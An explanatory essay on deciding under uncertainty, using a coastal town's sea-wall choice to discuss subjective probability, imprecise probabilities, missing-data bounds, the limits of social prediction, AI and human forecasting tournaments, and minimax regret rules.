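Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy defined probability by what a person would do, rather than by how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if the sea rises a lot. If a council member would be willing either to buy or to sell it at 30, her probability for a large rise is 0.3. Savage later extended the idea from bets to choices in general. On this view, anyone who invests in a copper mine reveals something about how probable they think a high copper price is, even if, as Keynes argued, the evidence gives no basis for calculating that probability.

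The best-known argument that her prices should obey the rules of probability is the sure-loss argument, or "Dutch book". Suppose she prices the ticket on a medium rise at 30 and the ticket on a large rise at 10, but values a ticket that pays on either at 50. Since the two rises cannot both happen, the combined ticket should cost 40. A bookmaker can sell her the combined ticket for 50 and buy the separate tickets from her for 30 and 10, and she loses 10 whatever happens.

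| | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid and received for tickets | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Winnings on the combined ticket | 0 | +100 | +100 |
| Payout on the medium-rise ticket | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Payout on the large-rise ticket | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

She loses 10 whatever the sea does. If she had priced the combined ticket too low, the bookmaker would have reversed every trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general theorem that any prices that violate the axioms of probability allow a set of bets with a guaranteed loss. In 1955 two mathematicians independently proved the converse, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

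Like Savage's axioms, the argument requires her probabilities to be consistent, not accurate, so prices of 1, 1 and 98 for the three rises would pass the test. The threat of losing money cannot justify even the demand for consistency, because she could decline to bet, or a bookmaker could take the wrong side and hand her a sure gain. It is better to read the loss as evidence that she has contradicted herself by valuing the same thing differently depending on whether it comes as one ticket or two.

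The argument also depends on her having one price at which she would both buy and sell, and this assumption matters more for Knight and Keynes. She might instead quote two prices, as currency dealers do, buying the large-rise ticket for at most 20 and selling it for at least 60. No bookmaker can exploit that gap. The blog post *The Credence Assumption* objects that nothing forces anyone to represent a belief by a single number, but it goes too far in concluding that sure-loss arguments disappear for those who refuse. If she would pay 60 for a ticket on a large rise and 60 for a ticket against it, she would pay 120 for a certain 100. Sure-loss arguments therefore still constrain people who quote two prices, but they don't require the two prices to be equal.

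### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's urn shows why someone might want two prices. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. There are four bets, all with the same prize.

| Bet | Winning colours | Winning balls |
|---|---|---|
| On red | Red | 30 |
| On blue | Blue | 0 to 60 |
| Against red | Blue, yellow | 60 |
| Against blue | Red, yellow | 30 to 90 |

People usually choose "on red" over "on blue" and "against red" over "against blue", each time taking the bet with the known number of winning balls. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first choice requires r > b and the second requires b + y > r + y, or b > r, so no single set of probabilities fits both. Because every bet has the same two outcomes, the prize or nothing, adjusting the utilities doesn't help, though it might for someone who is merely cautious about money.

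The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that many experiments have found this pattern of choices, but that some find it rarer than researchers usually suppose. It also reports a suggestion by the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that people in the laboratory are wary of bets because this is sensible in ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet on an urn may well know what is in it. If that is the explanation, the choices are compatible with ordinary probabilities and some distrust of the person offering the bet.

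The urn also illustrates Keynes's distinction between the balance of evidence and its weight. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in half of a hundred tosses gives heads a probability of 0.5, and someone who knows nothing about a possibly bent coin may give the same number on far less evidence. A believer in single probabilities can point out that a run of heads would barely change the first estimate but would change the second a lot. This difference is real, but it doesn't affect the expected utility of a single bet on the next toss, which is the same for either coin.

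### Numbers without grounds

Gilboa and colleagues gave the vaccine official no data on deaths, and they also describe a case with no information at all. A university advertises a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites", and you don't know what either word means or which discipline it belongs to. What is the probability that all cydophines are abordites? An answer of 50% looks neutral because it treats yes and no as equally likely. But you could also count four possibilities: all cydophines are abordites, all abordites are cydophines, nothing is both, or the two classes are logically unrelated. Spreading belief evenly over those gives 25%.

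The same trouble arises with real quantities. Suppose the council knows only that the sea will take between 20 and 100 years to rise by a metre. If it spreads its probability evenly over the years, the chance that the sea rises by a metre within 60 years is 50%. But the council could express the same knowledge by saying that the sea will rise by between 1 and 5 centimetres a year. If it spreads its probability evenly over the speeds, the chance becomes 83%.

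Gilboa and colleagues conclude that rational beliefs must be consistent with each other and with the evidence. Savage's axioms require only the first kind of consistency. Gilboa and colleagues compare a clash between the two requirements to a moral conflict. For example, you may think it right to give money to a beggar and also think that equally poor people deserve equal help, but be unable to do both. When the evidence is insufficient, one could give up either the completeness axiom or the sure-thing principle.

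A defender of Savage can reply that the council has to do something, and that whatever it does will be consistent with some probabilities and not others. That is true, but we can infer very little about the council's probabilities from one decision. If the probability of a medium rise stays at 30%, building the high wall is consistent with any probability of a large rise above about 25%. To arrive at an exact figure, the council would have to make many more choices, most of them hypothetical, and it would have no better grounds for those.

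### Limits that more data cannot remove

More data alone may not solve the council's problem. The econometrician Charles Manski has spent much of his career on problems of this kind. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which would remain even with an infinite sample.

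Suppose the council asks a random sample of households whether they would accept a buy-out. Of those it asks, 60% answer, and half of these say yes. The households known to be willing make up 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the total. If all the silent households would refuse, the true share is 30%. If all of them would accept, it is 30% + 40% = 70%. In general, when a share a of the people asked reply and a share s of the replies are yes, the true share lies between

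a × s and a × s + (1 − a)

and the width of the range is the share who did not reply. With 1,000 households in the sample, the usual margin of error on the 50% figure is about 4 points. With a million it would be about a tenth of a point. But if 40% still fail to answer, the range still runs from 30% to 70%.

Only assumptions or a different kind of data can narrow it. The council could knock on doors. If half of the silent households then answered and 30% of these said yes, the range would become 36% to 56%. Or it could assume something about how far the silent households differ from the rest:

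| Assumed difference from the households that answered | Share willing to accept |
|---|---|
| No limit | 30% to 70% |
| At most 20 points | 42% to 58% |
| At most 10 points | 46% to 54% |
| None | 50% |

Moving down the table requires stronger assumptions, and Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" states that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." Statisticians call the assumption in the bottom row "missing at random", and it is by far the most common in practice. It is doubtful here because households that have already decided to leave may ignore the council's letters. A sensible approach is to assume no more than the decision requires. If a buy-out is worth doing when at least 40% take part, the council can stop at the second row.

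A committed Bayesian would instead put a probability distribution on how many of the silent households would accept. Dominitz and Manski object that there is rarely a credible basis for choosing one, and the survey can't correct a bad choice. An analyst who expects 30% of the silent households to accept will estimate 42% acceptance overall, while one who expects 70% will estimate 58%. Their estimates would differ by just as much if the survey were ten times as large with the same response rate.

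The problem can be severe in election polls. In a May 2024 poll that Dominitz and Manski examined, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the data place his support anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%. Hardly anyone believes either extreme, so people are relying on other knowledge. It is useful to ask what that knowledge is and how much it narrows the range.

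The same arithmetic applies to the effects of policies. Imagine 100 similar coastal towns, of which 30 built walls and 20 of those prospered. If all 100 had built walls, between 20 and 90 would have prospered. The data alone can't narrow that range, because nobody can observe how the other 70 would have done with walls. In an ideal randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the missing results resemble the observed ones. But towns choose whether to build a wall, and those that expect it to work are more likely to build one, so the other 70 might have fared differently. Climate forecasts face a similar limit. Dominitz and Manski point out that there is only one climate history to learn from, and several models fit it reasonably well but disagree about the future.

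### Could AI find a way round it?

Dominitz and Manski doubt that current AI, which is built on machine learning, will do better than people at this. They found that published machine-learning research uses the same methods statisticians already use to handle missing data, such as dropping incomplete records, reweighting the rest or filling the gaps with artificial values. Nearly all of these methods assume that data are missing at random. They found no research that used weaker assumptions and reported a range.

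Dominitz and Manski also deny that very large data sets solve the problem of households that don't reply. They say no general result shows that, if a system knows enough about each household, such as its age, income and house price, those that didn't reply will answer like similar ones that did. Data can be missing at random given a short list of characteristics but not given a longer one. They add that machine-learning researchers have focused far more on the quantity of their data than on its quality.

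The arithmetic limits any reasoner, however intelligent, because the missing answers are not in the data. AI might still be better than people at finding credible assumptions, or at thinking of a tax record that would fill the gap. Dominitz and Manski's conclusion on this point is best read as an informed doubt, since they rely on a reading of published methods and report no tests of AI systems. They acknowledge that companies may have unpublished methods, and that AI may one day deal with uncertainty in ways no human can now imagine.

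### Keeping a range

If neither consistency nor evidence determines a single probability, the council could use several. Imprecise probability represents a belief with a set of probability assignments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion and revise it in the usual way when evidence arrives.

Let the two councils from earlier be the members of such a committee.

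| Probabilities of small, medium and large rise | Low wall | High wall | Buy-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 60 | 41 | 25 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0 | 33 | 25 |

The high wall ranks above the buy-out under both probability assignments in the set, so the town can drop the buy-out without deciding which assignment is right. The two assignments rank the two walls differently, so choosing between the walls takes a further rule, such as picking the option whose lowest expected value in the set is highest. This cautious rule also accounts for the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn, which are to bet on red rather than blue, and against red rather than against blue. The lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on blue, and 2/3 for a bet against red and 1/3 for a bet against blue.

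Someone can give a range of probabilities without being unsure what they believe. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that declining to give a single number can be a clear-headed judgment that the evidence supports none. But a range can be too wide to be useful. If the council admits every possible opinion, it will include some that no amount of evidence can change, and the range will never narrow. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that this "belief inertia" is not a problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs.

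### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that probability ranges lead to foolish choices. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It seems silly to give an exact probability, such as 54%, that the next object will be toothpaste, and a range from 10% to 80% seems about right. Elga thinks a perfectly rational person would still have an exact probability, because nobody can give an acceptable account of how a range should guide action.

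He considers someone who cares only about money and is about to receive two offers on some claim H, one right after the other. She knows that both are coming and learns nothing about H in between.

- Bet A: she loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees her $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. If she gives H a single probability x, bet A is worth 15 − 25x, which is positive when x is below 60%, and bet B is worth 25x − 10, which is positive when x is above 40%. Every value of x meets at least one of these conditions. But if her probability is the range from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so it seems she may refuse each of them and give up a certain $5.

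A town could do the same. Suppose H is a large rise in sea level, bet A is building houses on the low ground, bet B is building a pumping station, and the stakes are in millions. A council that rejects the houses because the sea may rise a lot, and the pumping station because it may not, gives up the sure 5 million it would have gained by doing both.

Elga examines several repairs and rejects them all. The bettor could use the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45 to her, which is the false precision she wanted to avoid. Her range could narrow to fit each choice she makes, but then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. She could refuse bet A and plan to accept bet B. Elga replies that when she is offered bet B, its payoffs are the same as if she had never heard of bet A, and she cares only about payoffs.

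Some defenders of ranges, including Levi, accept that refusing both bets can be rational, while others deny that ranges permit it. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the objection fails if an imprecise belief is a case of vagueness, like that of "tall". Every way of making the range exact makes at least one bet worth taking, though which bet varies.

Elga changed his position in response to people who defend choosing by the lowest expected value, including Sahlin and Weirich in *Unsharp sharpness*. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the numbers. On its own, bet A has a lowest expected value of −5 and bet B one of −7.5, so someone who follows this rule refuses either. But if she looks ahead, she can see that after taking bet A she would add bet B, because the two together give her a certain 5 instead of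 a lowest expected value of −5. She can also see that after refusing bet A she would refuse bet B too. Her decision about bet A is therefore a choice between 5 and 0, and she takes both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga conceded in 2012 that his argument does not defeat this rule, but noted another odd consequence: it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more broadly that his assumptions about rational choice are too strong.

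Mahtani is not satisfied with the looking-ahead reply, because it assumes people can predict their own next choice. People without a definite probability tend to waver, and might take a bet but turn down the same bet five minutes later with no new evidence. Mahtani thinks rules about plans or whole sequences of choices are more promising, if someone can answer Elga's objections to them.

These difficulties are less serious for a town than for a lone gambler. A council can write down its decision rule, and when it approves the houses it can sign a contract committing it to the pumps. Precise probabilities would also help the town little if each department had its own. If the housing department puts the chance of a large rise at 70%, it will reject the houses, and if the works department puts it at 30%, it will reject the pumps. The town then loses its 5 million even though both probabilities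 are precise. A shared probability, even a baseless one, would prevent this, but so would requiring officials to consider the two projects together.

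## How well social outcomes can be predicted

The council would worry less about where its probabilities came from if such forecasts were usually accurate. Researchers have compared forecasts with outcomes mostly for individual lives and events in the news, which are easier to score than the future of a shoreline.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

An American study has followed thousands of children born in large cities around 2000. Researchers interviewed the parents at birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, and later also questioned the children and their teachers. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues turned the study into a contest, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). Before releasing the answers from age 15, they invited other researchers to predict six of them: the child's school grades, the child's grit,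 the household's material hardship, eviction, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

Each team received 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, all from the child's first nine years, and the six outcomes for half of the families. It then had to predict the outcomes for the rest. The organisers scored all 160 teams on families whose results they had held back, using a measure called R²:

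R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

An R² of 0 means the predictions were no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 means they were perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and for grades, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. Suppose guessing the average is typically off by 0.7 points for a child's grade point average, which runs from 1 to 4. An R² of 0.2 would reduce that error to 0.7 × √0.8, or about 0.63 points.

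The organisers also built a simple benchmark model from the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the same outcome, or a similar measure, when the child was 9. This model did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. For every outcome, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual outcomes, and combining entries hardly improved the predictions. The teams mostly failed on the same families, such as those whose children had unusually high or low grades and the few that had lost their homes.

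Because so many teams tried so many methods, lack of skill is unlikely to explain the result. The contest was also easier than real forecasting in one respect, because the teams could learn from the age-15 outcomes of similar families.

### Why the best model missed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2024, went back to 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They concentrated on school grades and deliberately included many children whose grades had been far above or below the winning model's prediction. They divide the error into two parts:

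expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error arises because people who look identical in the data have different outcomes, and learning error arises because the model's prediction for such a group differs from the group's true average. Suppose that, among children who gave the same answers, half end up with a grade average of 2 and half with 4, and the model predicts 2.8 for all of them. The true average is 3, so the irreducible error is 1 and the learning error is 0.2² = 0.04, which is all that a perfect model would remove.

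The interviews gave examples of irreducible error. Charles, a boy in the study, did well at an online school while he worked upstairs near his parents. In the term that counted, he worked in the basement and played video games, and his grades averaged 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. The change came after the last survey that the models could use. In other cases the cause already existed, but nobody had recorded it. Lola beat her prediction with the help of an elderly neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt, a network the survey had not measured. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, but this was the lowest answer available and did not convey how bad things were at home.

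Asking each family more questions can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Extra questions might have revealed Lola's neighbour, but each one multiplies the number of possible kinds of family, and the model has to learn from the same number of cases. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 facts and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a linear model would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 families.

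The interviews cannot show how much of the total error each cause explains. The amount of irreducible error also depends on the data collected. A survey with questions about neighbours would have left less of it, but no survey at age 9 could have recorded Charles's move to the basement.

### Hundreds more outcomes

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

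Some outcomes were much more predictable, but usually because they change slowly. The score for household income reached 0.53, and a model that used a single earlier fact did equally well. Across all outcomes, the median gain over such a one-fact model was 0.01. For height at 15, the complex model scored 0.62 and the simple model 0.33, but the simple model did as well as the complex one once it included height at age 9.

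Cantrell and colleagues predicted the five outcomes that both projects studied about as well as the Challenge's winners did. However, they used established methods and did not test newer ones such as TabPFN, a model trained in advance on many different tables of data. Nobody yet knows how much better those would do on these families. The choice of questions may matter more than the method. Cantrell and colleagues report that in a recent project on predicting births and adoptions, predictions from a small survey were better than those from the records of a whole population, largely because the survey included a question about whether people planned to have children.

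These results all concern individuals, but a council often needs to know only about a group. It may be able to estimate well how many households will accept a buy-out without knowing which ones will. If each of 1,000 households has a 50% chance of accepting and they decide independently, the share that accepts will fall between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate group averages well even when the people in each group vary a lot. But neighbours do not decide independently, which makes the share harder to predict.

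### Forecasting tournaments

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock spent two decades collecting tens of thousands of political forecasts from 284 experts and published the results in 2005. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules such as extrapolating the recent trend. They were also badly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave didn't match how often the events happened. About 15% of the events they had called impossible happened.

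Later tournaments had more hopeful results. Between 2011 and 2015, American intelligence agencies paid for a contest in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Tetlock's team identified a small group, the "superforecasters", who did much better than the rest year after year. They were more accurate 300 days before an event than the other volunteers were 100 days before it. But most of their questions ran for less than a year, far short of the fifty years the town's walls will stand, and the accuracy of Tetlock's earlier experts had fallen to roughly the level of chance at about five years.

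Knowing the subject does not seem to give forecasters much advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions about topics such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well.

### AI and the best human forecasters

AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters very quickly. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasts. The best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and always giving about 68%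 to the right answer scores 0.101.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that test. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed set of past human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that no entrant, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price.

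The tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid both problems with the 2024 baseline, because ten professional forecasters and the AI "bots" answer the same new questions at the same time, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. The score below is roughly 100 times the average difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that, on a typical yes-or-no question, the bots gave the right answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

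| Season | Score of the best bots as a team | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the earlier intervals come from Metaculus and its review *AI forecasting in 2026*. The professionals still held the top four places in Wilson's individual ranking, but the two teams' results are now too close to tell which is better.

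The questions are mostly about the next few months. In spring 2026, for example, Metaculus asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. AI has a clear advantage here because it can read so much. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the company that built the system, had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions.

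### Forecasts about AI

Forecasters have done worse on AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public missed by the most. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a survey at the end of 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

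These misses may be less independent than they look, because one wrong judgment about a trend can spoil several forecasts at once. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and that Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median survey answer for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, though the same survey was 20 points too low on a test of computer security.

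The social effects of AI don't fit the same pattern. Most forecasters expected no large change in output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a well-known set of AI predictions from 2021 and finds that the technical ones mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. This is only one set, but it shows that someone can be good at extending a technical trend but not at predicting what people will do about it.

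### People who watch each other

Unlucky events and missing data make social outcomes hard to predict, and social influence makes them harder. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed this in 2006 with an online music market, where more than 14,000 people listened to unknown songs and could download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others belonged to one of eight separate groups and could also see how often members of their own group had downloaded each song. The eight groups started out alike but produced different hits. One song ranked 26th of 48 among people who chose alone, first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but individual preferences were not enough to predict how popular the rest would become.

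A buy-out could go the same way. Most families may do what the first few do, for example selling because early sales persuade them that the street is finished. The share that accepts could then be 20% in one town and 80% in another with identical residents, so the range of 47% to 53% would no longer apply.

People also react to forecasts. In an example the sociologist Robert Merton gave in 1948, a sound bank fails because its customers hear that it will. A forecaster can sometimes allow for such reactions. Suppose that if the council publishes a forecast that a share f of households will accept, a share 0.2 + 0.6f will actually accept. A forecast of 30% would lead 38% to accept, but a forecast of 50% would be correct. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecast that comes true when published exists whenever the public's reaction varies smoothly enough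 with the forecast and stays within limits. To find it, the forecaster still has to know how people will react. If they react strongly, there may be several such forecasts, and by choosing which one to publish the council would also be deciding the result.

### The planner's knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought planners faced a more basic problem than forecasting. From 1920 onwards, economists argued over whether a socialist state could allocate resources sensibly without markets. Hayek's best-known contribution to this debate, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), holds that the facts a planner needs are scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, such as a shipper who knows which steamers are half empty this week. Prices let these people coordinate without pooling what they know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users economise on it, though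 few of them know that the mine has closed.

Hayek later added that competition is a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. This half of the argument is harder for a planner to answer, because the planner cannot collect such facts until people act. A homeowner on the low ground may not know what price she would accept until a buyer makes a real offer, and a builder may find a cheaper way to raise houses only because a rival is winning all the work.

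The opposing case is that the limits Hayek described were those of paper and telephones. The economist Oskar Lange, who had argued in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, wrote in an essay published in 1967 that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. Today's supporters of planning can point to giant retailers, which manage millions of products internally by computer, and to sensors and purchase records that report local conditions within minutes. AI strengthens this case, since a system that reads Vatican newsletters to forecast the Pope's travels gathers the kind of scattered facts that Hayek thought no central planner could gather.

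In *The AI Calculation Debate*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes Hayek's side on many questions. He argues that AI, like a planner, may lack the data to foresee how people will influence each other, or how timing and circumstance will affect what they do. A faster computer doesn't supply those data. The example of the retailers also supports Hayek to some extent, because they buy at market prices and learn what customers want from how they spend their own money.

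Computing power has therefore overcome a good part of the argument about scattered knowledge, at least where someone has written the knowledge down or a machine can record it. It has done less to overcome the argument about discovery. A planner with enough computing power could run many small trials and learn from them, as retailers do with prices, but the town has only one shoreline to experiment on.

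### What a forecast can do for a decision

A weak forecast can still be useful. Suppose that 100 of the town's 1,000 families will lose their homes next year, and that the council can afford to help 100 families. If it chose them at random, it would reach about 10 of the families who will lose their homes. With a model whose R² is only 0.05, the level of the best eviction predictions in the Challenge, it could pick out 100 families with a 30% risk, leaving the rest with a risk of about 8%. It would then reach 30. It would still miss the other 70, and 70 of the families it helped would have kept their homes anyway. These errors are tolerable when the help is a visit from an adviser, but much less so when an agency uses the score to take something away from people.

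Even an accurate forecast may be useless if it isn't relevant to the choice. The council needs to know what would happen to the school if it bought out the low ground and what would happen if it didn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such "if" questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters on "if" questions.

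Even a correct answer to an "if" question can mislead, because towns that choose a buy-out may have been about to lose their schools anyway. To isolate the effect of the buy-out, a forecaster would have to compare cases that are alike in every other relevant respect. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people but manageable for AI. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has measured how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the question with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can change one decision and replay the rest.

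Tournament organisers also choose questions that have a deadline and a clear test of who was right. The council could ask an AI system how many households will have accepted an offer by June, and might get a very accurate answer. The system could not settle whether the town will be a better place to live, because residents disagree about what that means. Even an excellent forecast of sea level would not alert the council to river water trapped behind the wall. An AI system might identify that problem if someone asked what the plan had overlooked, but these tournaments score only answers to questions that someone else has already written.

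## Choosing without agreed probabilities

Suppose the council is still divided after seeing the forecasts, and nobody can show whose probabilities are right. The council can still drop any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse. Almost all decision theorists accept that step, but it rules out none of the town's three projects, because each is the best at some sea level. The council needs a rule for comparing whole rows of outcomes without agreed probabilities.

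### Two ways of preparing for the worst

The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcomes are −60 for the low wall, 20 for the high wall and 25 for the buy-out, so the rule picks the buy-out. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this rule in a 1950 book. Dominitz and Manski recount that Savage, reviewing the book a year later, objected to the rule's pessimism and suggested looking at regret instead.

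The regret of an option in a given state is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome available in that state. If the sea rises a little, the low wall has the best outcome, 90. The high wall's outcome is 40, so its regret is 50.

| | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 0 | 10 | 85 | 85 |
| High wall | 50 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Buy-out | 65 | 25 | 0 | 65 |

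The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the high wall.

A third rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. The buy-out scores highest if the best outcome gets less than a sixth of the weight, the low wall if it gets more than two thirds, and the high wall if it gets anything in between. *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* applies the same formula to the highest and lowest probabilities an event could have, and argues that only equal weights are rational. Applied to the town's table, equal weights give the high wall 35, the buy-out 25 and the low wall 15.

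### When people agree on a range

The council may know more than these rules use. Suppose its members' probabilities for the three rises run from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to equal weights, and that the council admits every blend of the two. The expected values at the ends of the range are:

| | At (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | At equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 60 | 23.3 |
| High wall | 41 | 36.7 |
| Buy-out | 25 | 25 |

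Under worst-case expected utility, the cautious rule for imprecise probabilities, the council compares the lowest figure in each row and chooses the high wall. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under some admissible probabilities. It allows both walls but excludes the buy-out, because the high wall is better throughout the range. A strict rule allowing only options that are best under all admissible probabilities would leave the council no option.

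Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) object in *Tough enough?* that all these rules give too much power to a few members of the imaginary committee. The permissive rule allows an option that one member favours even if a hundred others think it disastrous. Under worst-case expected utility, only the most pessimistic member's estimate of each option counts.

An obvious repair is to count the members on each side, but that requires weighting them. If the two ends of the range get equal weight, the low wall averages 41.7 and the high wall 38.8, so the council would choose the low wall. It would then be maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities, halfway between the two ends. Savage raised this objection to weighting probabilities by further probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply, that weights on opinions are probabilities only if exactly one of the opinions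 is correct. Someone who thinks the evidence supports the whole range, and no single point in it, can deny that exactly one is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how many people this reply will persuade.

### The option nobody takes

Now suppose an engineering firm proposes a storm barrier across the bay. It would be worth −50 after a small rise, 0 after a medium one and 120 after a large one. The barrier raises the best available outcome for a large rise from 25 to 120, so every other project's regret in that column goes up by 95.

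| | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 0 | 10 | 180 | 180 |
| High wall | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Buy-out | 65 | 25 | 95 | 95 |
| Barrier | 140 | 50 | 0 | 140 |

Minimax regret now picks the buy-out instead of the wall, even though the council does not build the barrier and nobody has learned anything new about the wall or the buy-out. The rule is also odd in another way. The barrier has a smaller maximum regret than each of the other three projects when the council compares them in pairs, but it loses when the council compares all four together.

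This flaw matters most when the people who propose options have an interest in the result. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that any option that is strictly best in at least one state can be made to win by adding a suitable option. A builder who wants the low wall could propose a seafront scheme worth 175 after a small rise and −60 otherwise. The largest regrets would then be 85 for the low wall, 110 for the scheme, 135 for the high wall and 150 for the buy-out, so the low wall would win. All three of the town's projects are best in some state, so whoever controls the list of options can make any of them win.

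Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring each option against the median outcome in a state instead of the best. An extreme proposal moves the median much less. On the town's table, this version picks the high wall with or without the barrier, but they show that a rejected project can still affect which others go ahead. They also prove that a rule that smoothly combines regrets into one score can prevent a third option from ever reversing its ranking of two others only if the rule is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

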